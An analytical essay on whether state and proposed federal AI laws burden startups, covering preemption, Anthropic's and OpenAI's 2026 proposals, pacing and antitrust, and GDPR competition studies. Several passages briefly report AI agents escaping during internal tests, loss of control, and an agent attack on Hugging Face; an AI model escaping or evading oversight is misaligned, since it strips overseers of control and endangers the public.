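Supporters of an override make three arguments. First, a company selling software over the internet has customers in every state, so it may have to follow every state's AI law. Second, the legal work is a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Third, nobody knows what the states will pass next year, which may deter investors from funding a product that a new law could make unsaleable.

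The cost of complying with state AI laws depends heavily on whether the laws differ. Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with one state's law takes $50,000 of legal and engineering work, and that 20 states have such laws. If each law requires separate work, the total is $1 million, which is 20 percent of revenue for a startup with $5 million in sales and 0.002 percent for a company with $50 billion. If the laws are identical, the startup can do the work once for about $50,000, or 1 percent of its revenue. If they differ, it may still be able to follow the strictest law everywhere, unless two laws directly conflict.

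The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, makes the case in more detail in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, argues that companies spend time on state-specific features and contracts instead of improving their products. He adds that a single state that lets individuals sue can raise insurance costs, or even lead insurers to refuse cover. Insurance matters particularly to startups, because a large company can pay for a lawsuit itself.

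### What the numbers measure

Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. People who cite only the first figure make the patchwork look almost nine times as large as it was, since companies only have to keep track of a bill that fails, not comply with it. New York's legislators introduced 131 bills and enacted five, and ten states enacted none.

Even the count of 131 laws is a poor measure of the burden. A ban on stalking people with a robot, which North Dakota passed that year, counts as much as a law that makes companies test their products. The data are also from 10 July 2025, before any of the three frontier safety laws had been signed, so the best-known figure for the patchwork includes none of them. Wagener predicts that each state could pass two or three more AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws", but does not name two existing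 laws that a company cannot obey at the same time.

His estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 has two parts:

- **Cheaper contracts, $39 billion.** Workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive, according to CCIA's own research. Wagener assumes that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20 percent, which gives a 3 percent gain (0.15 × 0.20), and applies this to $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services.
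- **Higher tax receipts, $561 billion.** The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast that AI would raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener takes 17.3 percent of the extra output, the usual federal share, and adds up ten years of it.

The second calculation counts everything AI is expected to add to the economy as a benefit of preemption, which would be right only if state laws would otherwise prevent the entire gain. If they prevented a tenth of it, the extra tax revenue would be about $56 billion. CCIA has also published a version of the estimate that comes to at most $269 billion, less than half as much. Neither version measures what a startup spends on compliance.

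The US Chamber of Commerce draws more directly on small businesses' own experience. Writing for the Chamber, Jordan Crenshaw reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about rising legal and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws, and that a third may scale back. These figures measure owners' worries rather than actual costs, and most small businesses use AI tools but don't develop them.

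Crenshaw also cites a California privacy rule on automated decisions, which officials expected to cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. But the privacy act behind the rule generally covers companies with more than about $26 million in yearly revenue, or those that trade heavily in personal data, so many startups are exempt. The rule also does not address catastrophic risk.

### Which state laws bind a startup

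The patchwork argument is weakest for the three frontier safety laws, which are nearly identical and apply to almost no startups. A startup that sells a chatbot for dentists, for example, does not have to comply with any of them. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

The same startup cannot ignore laws on how companies use AI. New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, whatever the size of the employer, and a young company selling such a tool may have to arrange the audit to win customers. Colorado's original act excused small businesses that used AI from some duties but gave no such relief to small developers of the systems it covered, so a founder building software to screen loan applicants had good reason to fear it.

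State laws on companion chatbots support both sides of the argument. New York requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California requires similar reminders for users known to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. A startup can satisfy both rules by sending the fuller reminder to everyone, so the difference between them costs almost nothing. But California also lets injured users sue companies of any size for at least $1,000 per violation, so a few hundred successful claims could ruin a small operator.

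The FRONTIER Act would do little for small developers. It would override state frontier safety laws, which already exempt startups, but preserve most state rules on the use of AI and on protecting minors. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". It would do that for OpenAI and Anthropic, but a startup that makes a hiring tool would still face the same state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have helped that startup much more because it covered nearly all state AI laws, but it would also have left job applicants and chatbot users with less protection.

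### Who made the argument and who paid for it

The venture capital firm a16z has done the most to make preemption a cause for small companies. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, published a "Little Tech Agenda" in July 2024 and promised to support politicians who favoured startups. The firm has many startups to protect, but it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, which are among the companies the frontier laws were written to cover.

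In August 2025 a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It began with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among the largest donors. Others included investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The group campaigned for a single national AI framework and against some supporters of state laws, including Alex Bores in New York.

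The trade groups mostly represent larger companies. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted when it reported the $600 billion estimate. The US Chamber of Commerce, which has members of every size, supported a moratorium in late 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). Free-market groups also joined the push, writing in Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) that a temporary override would "promote competition".

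An argument about small developers can be true even when large companies make it, but the main backers of this one asked for an override of state duties before there were federal duties to replace them. When Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, CCIA was not among them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If CCIA wanted only uniform rules, it had reason to welcome the bill, at least for frontier safety. It may have wanted a broader override, fewer duties, or both.

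Anthropic took the other side in 2025. In June, Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift was about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised by then. Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded Public First Action, also led ARI, so Anthropic's money had some connection to the campaign for strong state laws.

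Anthropic did not oppose every override. In October, Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill to replace all three state frontier laws with federal rules. After critics objected, the company said it would revise the preemption language. OpenAI had meanwhile moved closer to the states with its "reverse federalism" approach, though it still warned of "chaos at the state level" in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

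By late 2026, the two companies' positions therefore differed less than their political spending suggested. Both wanted a national standard, and both could accept the existing state laws. A leading developer has more to fear from laws that may follow, such as the mandatory standards California is preparing. A federal ceiling would protect it from those laws but would probably make no difference to a startup below the thresholds.

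### Whom an override would help

Supporters' best example is a ten-person company that sells hiring software in 30 states. It has to study every new law on automated decisions, and it cannot afford a lobbyist in each capital to explain how a draft would affect its product. A single federal law would save it money and make it more attractive to investors. Larger rivals would save more in total, but the small company would save a greater share of its revenue, so a broad override could help it compete with them.

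Opponents can accept all of this and still reject an override of frontier safety laws. The company depends on a model that someone else built, so those laws cost it nothing and may even benefit it. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, is much smaller than OpenAI. A law that makes a leading developer report such failures protects smaller companies, including its customers, as well as the public.

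Large developers would therefore gain nearly all of the direct benefit from overriding state frontier safety laws. Filing one set of paperwork instead of three similar ones would save them a trivial amount relative to their revenue, so they would gain more from protection against stricter state laws. Whether the public should accept that depends on the federal rules offered in return. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow narrow preemption only if the federal framework is strong, with the government checking models until there are enough approved private assessors. That is a reasonable bargain, but Congress would have to fund the assessors before it overrides the states.

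If small companies were the main concern, Congress could exempt firms below a certain revenue from some state AI laws and leave larger firms' duties unchanged. None of the main proposals did this. Such an exemption would also have a drawback, because a biased program harms the applicants it rejects just as much when a startup made it.

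## The 2026 proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI for binding rules and a slower pace

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal AI law, eight days apart. Under both plans, outsiders would test the most capable models, which goes beyond the disclosure that SB 53 requires. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law that would let an agency stop a company from training a model at all. Critics again accused the leading developers of shutting out rivals, and they had a further reason for suspicion this time because AI companies were also seeking permission to agree with one another on how fast to develop AI.

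### Why disclosure no longer seemed enough

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with Anthropic's plan, explains the change. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure, which would give legislators the evidence to write better rules later.

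Amodei says that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview then proved that the most capable models threaten cybersecurity. He thinks biological risks may soon follow. He now compares AI with aircraft, cars and medicines, and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests.

This history leaves out his Senate testimony of July 2023, in which he asked for mandatory tests before release. In 2026, Anthropic partly returned to that position. He first asked for binding tests when OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic, which is some evidence that he did not want them only to protect a lead.

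### What Anthropic proposed in June

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes regulating only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the plan would cover more models, but the financial thresholds would exempt every small company. The spending test would also cover a well-funded startup with no sales, which has only light duties under SB 53.

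Mid-sized companies would face lighter requirements under Anthropic's plan than under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July. For example, a developer might train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, spend $400 million a year on AI and earn $50 million. The House bill would require it to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, while Anthropic's plan would require nothing.

A covered developer would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also have to publish a safety framework, certify each year that it had followed the framework, and report on its overall risks every six months. Anthropic was already publishing risk reports by August 2026, so other developers would have to adopt something close to Anthropic's practice. Dickinson's complaint about companies turning their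 habits into "best practices" applies here, although a rival large enough to be covered could copy the format cheaply.

Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also need an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign top-rated ones in high-stakes cases.

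Anthropic offered several designs for the power to block a model. In the main one, an agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

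The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also listed ways to limit the officials' power. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with a faster route for imminent dangers. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a developer could appeal quickly. Equal standards and quick appeals would help a newcomer more than they would help Google, because a large company has other ways to deal with an unfair official.

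Another suggested limit would weaken the plan by allowing the agency to act only on the four listed violations, not on its own judgement of the risk. If government scientists saw a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed, they could not act on it unless the government had taken over the evaluator's job, which Anthropic suggests as a later possibility.

Amodei's comparison with aviation makes the plan sound stricter than it is. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator certifies it, but Anthropic's plan does not require permission before each release, or expressly require the evaluator to finish its work by then. The blocking power is closer to a product recall than to a licence, and it would not impose the long wait that makes licensing so hard on a company with one product. A newcomer could still face delays if the few qualified evaluators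 were busy with larger clients.

The plan's list of reportable incidents has a serious gap, which Anthropic carried over from SB 53. The theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody got hurt, but a loss of control would count only if it killed or injured someone. A federal law with that wording probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face a month later, which California's law also did not cover.

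### OpenAI's tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a foundation for federal law. It would add a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, before the most capable models are released. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or forbid a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded.

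| | Anthropic's plan | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who would be covered | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | "Large frontier developers" and the most capable models, with no figures |
| Who would test | Independent evaluators, perhaps a government agency later | CAISI before release, and private auditors and assessors periodically |
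| Could government block a model? | Yes, with several possible procedures | No |
| What would happen to state laws | Congress could override them narrowly, if federal rules were at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals | Congress would override those on the same frontier risks once the federal system was in place |

If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Startups would not have to wait months for an understaffed agency, but the exception would apply to every developer. As the Institute for Security and Technology points out, the requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

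OpenAI said that its rules should not create unnecessary barriers for startups or lock "today's industry structure into law". The Institute's analyst, Fatima Faisal Khan, replied that the audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for a startup entering the top tier. Without a stated threshold or a decision about who pays, nobody can say how much they would cost a startup. Anthropic gives figures, which make its promise to small companies much easier to check.

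Khan also doubted that CAISI could stay independent. OpenAI wanted it to design tests with developers and update its standards as the technology changed. Such an agency would be open to constant influence from whichever company knew the most. Khan noted that there were only about five leading laboratories, so a government team might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

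OpenAI has asked that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and that they not buy products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. This could burden rivals while requiring almost nothing new of OpenAI, because leading American developers already let CAISI test their models. A startup that built its product on an untested open-weight model could lose government customers, even if its own work was sound. A government has good reason to avoid untested models, but the rule would be fair only if CAISI also evaluated open-weight models that nobody had paid it to test.

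### From testing models to slowing them down

Employees called for a slower pace before chief executives did. In late July, more than 1,000 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper, which is mainly about the risk of human extinction, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a certain level of capability gets built.

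In mid-September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, so progress keeps accelerating. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take control of machines across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, not to stop training them.

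Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, a step Anthropic committed to take immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Later that autumn the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that encouraged measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

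On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Michael Parekh, who writes for technology investors, summarises the details in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) and in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026):

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess every frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
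2. **Testing and auditing.** Agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models. The government could block a release or an internal training run, but only through a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company and check that its safety practices matched its descriptions.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.
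5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

For the fifth principle, Amodei had also considered a cap on the computing used for research into new capabilities. He came to prefer capability thresholds because they give a company a reason to make its models safer. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train models. They go much further than the June plan, which dealt mainly with released models, and they bring back many of the difficulties of the 2023 licensing proposals.

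Hours later Altman and Brockman published their own essay. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only after proving that their safeguards work. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September. Parekh points out that the essay gave government no role and proposed no way to enforce the limits.

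Because so many versions were circulating, people could easily end up arguing about different proposals. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, so opponents accused its supporters of wanting things they did not want, while supporters claimed benefits that might never arrive. The accusations below fit some proposals much better than others.

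### Whether the rules would keep newcomers out

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was the most prominent accuser. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his reaction on 15 September, a few days after Amodei's essay appeared. He said companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" if they also wanted an antitrust exemption. Ferguson did not name Anthropic, and said he was giving a personal opinion. He also had a stake, since an exemption would take power away from his agency, and he served an administration that wanted fewer AI rules.

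Anthropic's June plan is a poor example of a barrier to entry. If its reports and evaluations cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company that had just passed $500 million in AI revenue would spend only 2 percent of that revenue on them. Protecting model weights against foreign spies might cost far more, though the plan would scale security to the harm a theft could do.

Later versions are harder to judge, because the companies left open whom they would cover.

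| Proposal | Effect on the proposers | Effect on smaller or newer rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports and outside evaluation (Anthropic, June) | Bound | None below the money thresholds |
| CAISI evaluation before release (OpenAI, June) | Bound, but free to release the model anyway | Unclear without a threshold |
| No untested frontier systems in federal agencies (OpenAI, June) | Little, since CAISI already tests leading models | Could lose government customers |
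| Sharing reports of distillation attacks among covered developers (Anthropic, June) | Helps protect their models | Could make it harder to learn from leaders' models |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a model improves its successor (Amodei, November) | Bound | Unclear whether models behind the frontier would count |
| Blocking models above a capability threshold (Amodei, November) | Bound first, because they would reach it first | Unclear whether small developers would be exempt |

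Anthropic's proposal concerned unauthorised attempts at distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It would impose no duty on small rivals, but it would help established developers stop others from cheaply copying their models' abilities. The accusation that safety rules are a barrier to competitors therefore fits this proposal better than it fits the reporting rules.

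The speed limit would slow the leading developers most. On a hypothetical schedule of one new model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a third to a half of the time in which each model could help build the next. A rival whose AI could not yet do much research would lose less.

Capability thresholds could have the opposite effect. A leader with a large safety team might reach a threshold and meet its requirements after a few months of work, while a follower with a much smaller team could reach it a year later and fail to meet them. The follower might benefit from safety methods the leader had published, but if the leader kept them secret, the rule would protect the leader's position. Anthropic had said in June that a capability threshold might become necessary as dangerous models became cheaper to train. It did not say whether the plan would keep the money thresholds,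 which are its main protection for small developers.

### The antitrust exemption

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and an agreement to develop products more slowly is a clear example. In September Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In June OpenAI had asked for legal certainty so that developers could share information about threats, test methods and incidents. That was a much smaller request, since competitors can warn each other about a security flaw without agreeing to slow down.

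Gold's (2026) *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request by AI companies to both Congress and federal regulators for protection that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The headline indicates that the administration thought the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors.

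Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Their article appeared in the *Washington Monthly*'s section on monopolies. They do not oppose safety talks as such, and they propose a way to hold them until Washington shows real leadership.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This claim explains the suspicion. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but if they all slow down together, each can spend less on competing and keep its position, as in a cartel. The same agreement may also be the only way for companies to do safety work that would lose them customers if they did it alone.

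A voluntary agreement would not protect the leaders from outsiders for long. If they are six months ahead of a developer that has not joined, and they take three extra months over their next models while the outsider keeps its old pace, their lead shrinks to three months. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese developers would slow down too, because the American models they could distil or steal from would be less capable. The leaders would gain most by combining the agreement with rules that held outsiders back. Ferguson was therefore right to look at the two requests together, although he did not show that the proposed rules would hold outsiders back.

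In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of an anonymous panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. Miller, a lawyer at a firm that advises companies, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

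Joint work on tests and incidents therefore probably needs guidance at most. Competitors that want to agree on a maximum speed need something stronger, and it is safer for a public authority to set the limit. One of the Chamber's experts wanted this, arguing that developers had already shown they could not be trusted to put safety first. Amodei's November principles move in this direction, because an agency would decide which models to hold back. The charge of forming a cartel is strongest against the September plan and much weaker against a law based on those principles, because the companies would have far less to settle among themselves.

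### Who would do the policing

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry could not be trusted to restrain itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. A company in that position has more to gain than its rivals from keeping the current ranking in place.

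Karpf also criticized Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argued that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator such as METR, an independent research group that tests AI models, can publish a critical report, but it cannot fine Anthropic or shut it down.

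That is a good objection to the White House accord, to Anthropic's voluntary commitment and to the essay by Altman and Brockman. It is weaker against what Anthropic wanted from Congress. The June plan includes fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, and in September Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. By November he wanted agencies to have the power to stop training runs. He also opposed any liability shield for companies that complied, so injured people could still sue. Until Congress passes such a law, though, Karpf's description of the arrangement is accurate.

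### Open-weight models

Parekh notes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had disagreed about China and open-source AI all year. Both had money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who wants to run free ones.

Anthropic's rules for developers do not mention open-weight models, and a company below the financial thresholds could publish any model it liked. Two of the rules would cause trouble for companies above the thresholds that publish their weights. One requires a developer to protect its weights from theft, which makes no sense for weights that anyone may download. The plan could easily exempt such weights, as the EU's Code of Practice does for models less capable than one already available.

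The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that a ban on new releases might never end for an open developer. If an evaluator found that a released model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could bar its developer from releasing more models until it had corrected the violation. A closed developer could add a safeguard or withdraw the model, but an open developer cannot recall copies that other people have saved. Congress could let an open developer release new models that passed an evaluation, even if the violation involving the old one remained uncorrected. The developer would still have to be more careful than its closed rivals before first releasing a model, because its mistakes would be harder to undo.

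### What the proposers did themselves

People who want stricter rules complain instead that the two companies do not live up to their own proposals. Karpf observed that Amodei was very worried about the speed of AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. When Anthropic introduced its own version of the speed limit in November, it chose 14 days, although Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is a real disadvantage for a company in a race. Its shares still rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not see the delay as a disaster.

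The shorter wait is consistent with Amodei's argument for a law. A company that waits three months alone might lose its lead to one that does not wait, while a law would hold back both. But a company that wanted credit for caution without giving up much would make the same argument, and Anthropic's lobbying gives some reason for doubt. In June it said Congress should not override state laws without a rigorous federal system, yet by October it was circulating its draft bill to replace the three state frontier laws. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should be primarily a floor.

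OpenAI's actions have been less consistent with its proposals. Its blueprint praises New York's RAISE Act, but Brockman was one of the largest donors to the political fund that campaigned against the act's author. The blueprint would also require companies to report critical incidents involving "deployed models", a phrase that might not cover agents that escape during an internal test. In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of failing to disclose most such escapes to the public. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz chose to read the company's remarks on self-improving AI generously, but thought they did not admit the full scope of the problem.

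## What GDPR and other regulations did to competition

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition, and the 2026 proposals are not law. Economists know much more about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which took effect on 25 May 2018. Firms must protect the personal data they hold, keep records of how they use it, correct or delete it on request, and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The economist Jiménez Hernández notes that GDPR has no minimum firm size and applies to more than 20 million firms.

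Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed the studies and found that most, though not all, document harm to firms. He also warns that it is hard to find a comparison group unaffected by GDPR, because the law covers foreign firms that serve Europeans and many firms changed their practices worldwide.

### Why websites kept Google and dropped its competitors

A website usually relies on other companies to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked these suppliers at more than 27,000 popular websites. They scanned the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France. The first scan took place in the two days before GDPR took effect.

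Within a week of that date, the average number of suppliers per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, and small suppliers lost proportionally more business than large ones. The researchers measured concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share of the market and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers per site, after 1 week | Suppliers per site, after 27 weeks | Concentration, after 1 week | Concentration, after 27 weeks |
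|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for all of the first week's increase in concentration. Among the remaining suppliers, concentration fell by 6.2 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped only one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Google and Facebook also lost customers, with Facebook falling from 49.8 to 45.0 percent of the sites, but their competitors lost more.

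Johnson and colleagues suggest that a site might prefer a large supplier because its product is better or because it complies better with the law, which lowers the site's own legal risk. Their data cannot fully separate these explanations, but some results point to legal risk. Concentration rose by 19.3 percent among suppliers likely to use personal data and by only 5.6 percent among the rest. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites whose visitors were mostly European. Fear of fines could explain this, because a fine depends on worldwide revenue and a site that earns little in Europe has little reason to risk one.

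Consent requirements may separately favour large companies, because people may be more willing to click "accept" for a company they know, and a large company can ask once for many services. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) predicts that companies that deal directly with consumers will have an advantage over advertising firms that consumers never see. But Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by the same 25 points whether or not a site used a known consent tool. Few sites showed visitors a list of suppliers, so visitors had little chance to favour the famous ones. Consent therefore does not explain the rise in concentration among website suppliers, though it could still create an advantage elsewhere, for example for a social network over a new app.

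The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, and only advertising remained noticeably more concentrated. The later figures are less reliable than those for the first week. The study has no control group, and the use of suppliers had grown by about 6 percent in the year before GDPR, so some of the recovery may have happened anyway. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry for its cookie practices until December 2020, so sites may have dropped suppliers out of fear and taken them back when they saw no fines.

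In *European privacy law and global markets for data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that sites used fewer suppliers and that the market became more concentrated. Even sites that served only people outside the EU cut suppliers, although GDPR did not apply to them.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and estimates that GDPR reduced weekly visits by 4.88 percent after three months and by 10.02 percent after 18 months. A study that stopped at the end of 2018 would have missed half of the average loss. The smallest sites were among those that lost most, and the decline deepened with enforcement, though nearly a quarter of the sites gained visitors.

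### What data cost firms of different sizes

Surveys put the cost of GDPR compliance at between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for the largest firms. The lower figure cannot be typical, because if 20 million firms had each spent that much, the total would have been $34 trillion, roughly twice the EU's GDP in 2018. The surveys probably reached firms with unusually large compliance projects.

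*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. Two years after GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data than the US firms and did 15 percent less computing. The paper then examines how much more expensive data would have to become for a firm to reduce its storage and computing this much.

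The average estimate was 22.4 percent, ranging from 28.6 percent for the smallest fifth of firms to about 14 percent for the largest fifth. This is the clearest evidence that GDPR burdened small firms more, although it comes from a model of how firms use data rather than from their accounts.

The effect on a firm's total costs was much smaller. For software firms, the cost of data rose by 28.1 percent, but they spend far more on computing than on storing data, so the combined cost of the two rose by only 5.3 percent. That combined cost is about 11.8 percent of a software firm's spending, so total costs rose by about 0.6 percent. The increase was 0.16 percent in services and 0.08 percent in manufacturing. If total costs rose in proportion to the cost of data, the increase for a software firm in the smallest group would have been only about 0.3 percentage points larger than for one in the largest,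 a difference that would lead few firms to close.

But these figures cover only costs that grow with the amount of data. They leave out fixed costs, such as the data protection officer, the lawyers and the time managers spent working out what the law required, which should hurt small firms most. They also exclude multinationals. So the most careful study of costs by firm size does not measure the burden of fixed costs on small firms, which is what critics of AI rules usually have in mind.

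### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) is the study to cite for the view that GDPR devastated small developers. It follows 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps on offer fell by about a third in 2018, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

The apps that never appeared mattered more than the apps that disappeared, which had a combined market share of only about 3 percent. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, so GDPR deterred projects that would have succeeded as well as hopeless ones. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so when they launched fewer apps there were fewer hits. Using a model of demand, the researchers estimate that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps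 in the long run.

They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers mentioned paying for legal advice and data protection officers. This is better evidence of fixed costs than anything in the cloud data, but it does not include the amounts they paid.

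Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, dispute that GDPR drove the apps out. Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps, and the Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters. Less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue came from Europe.

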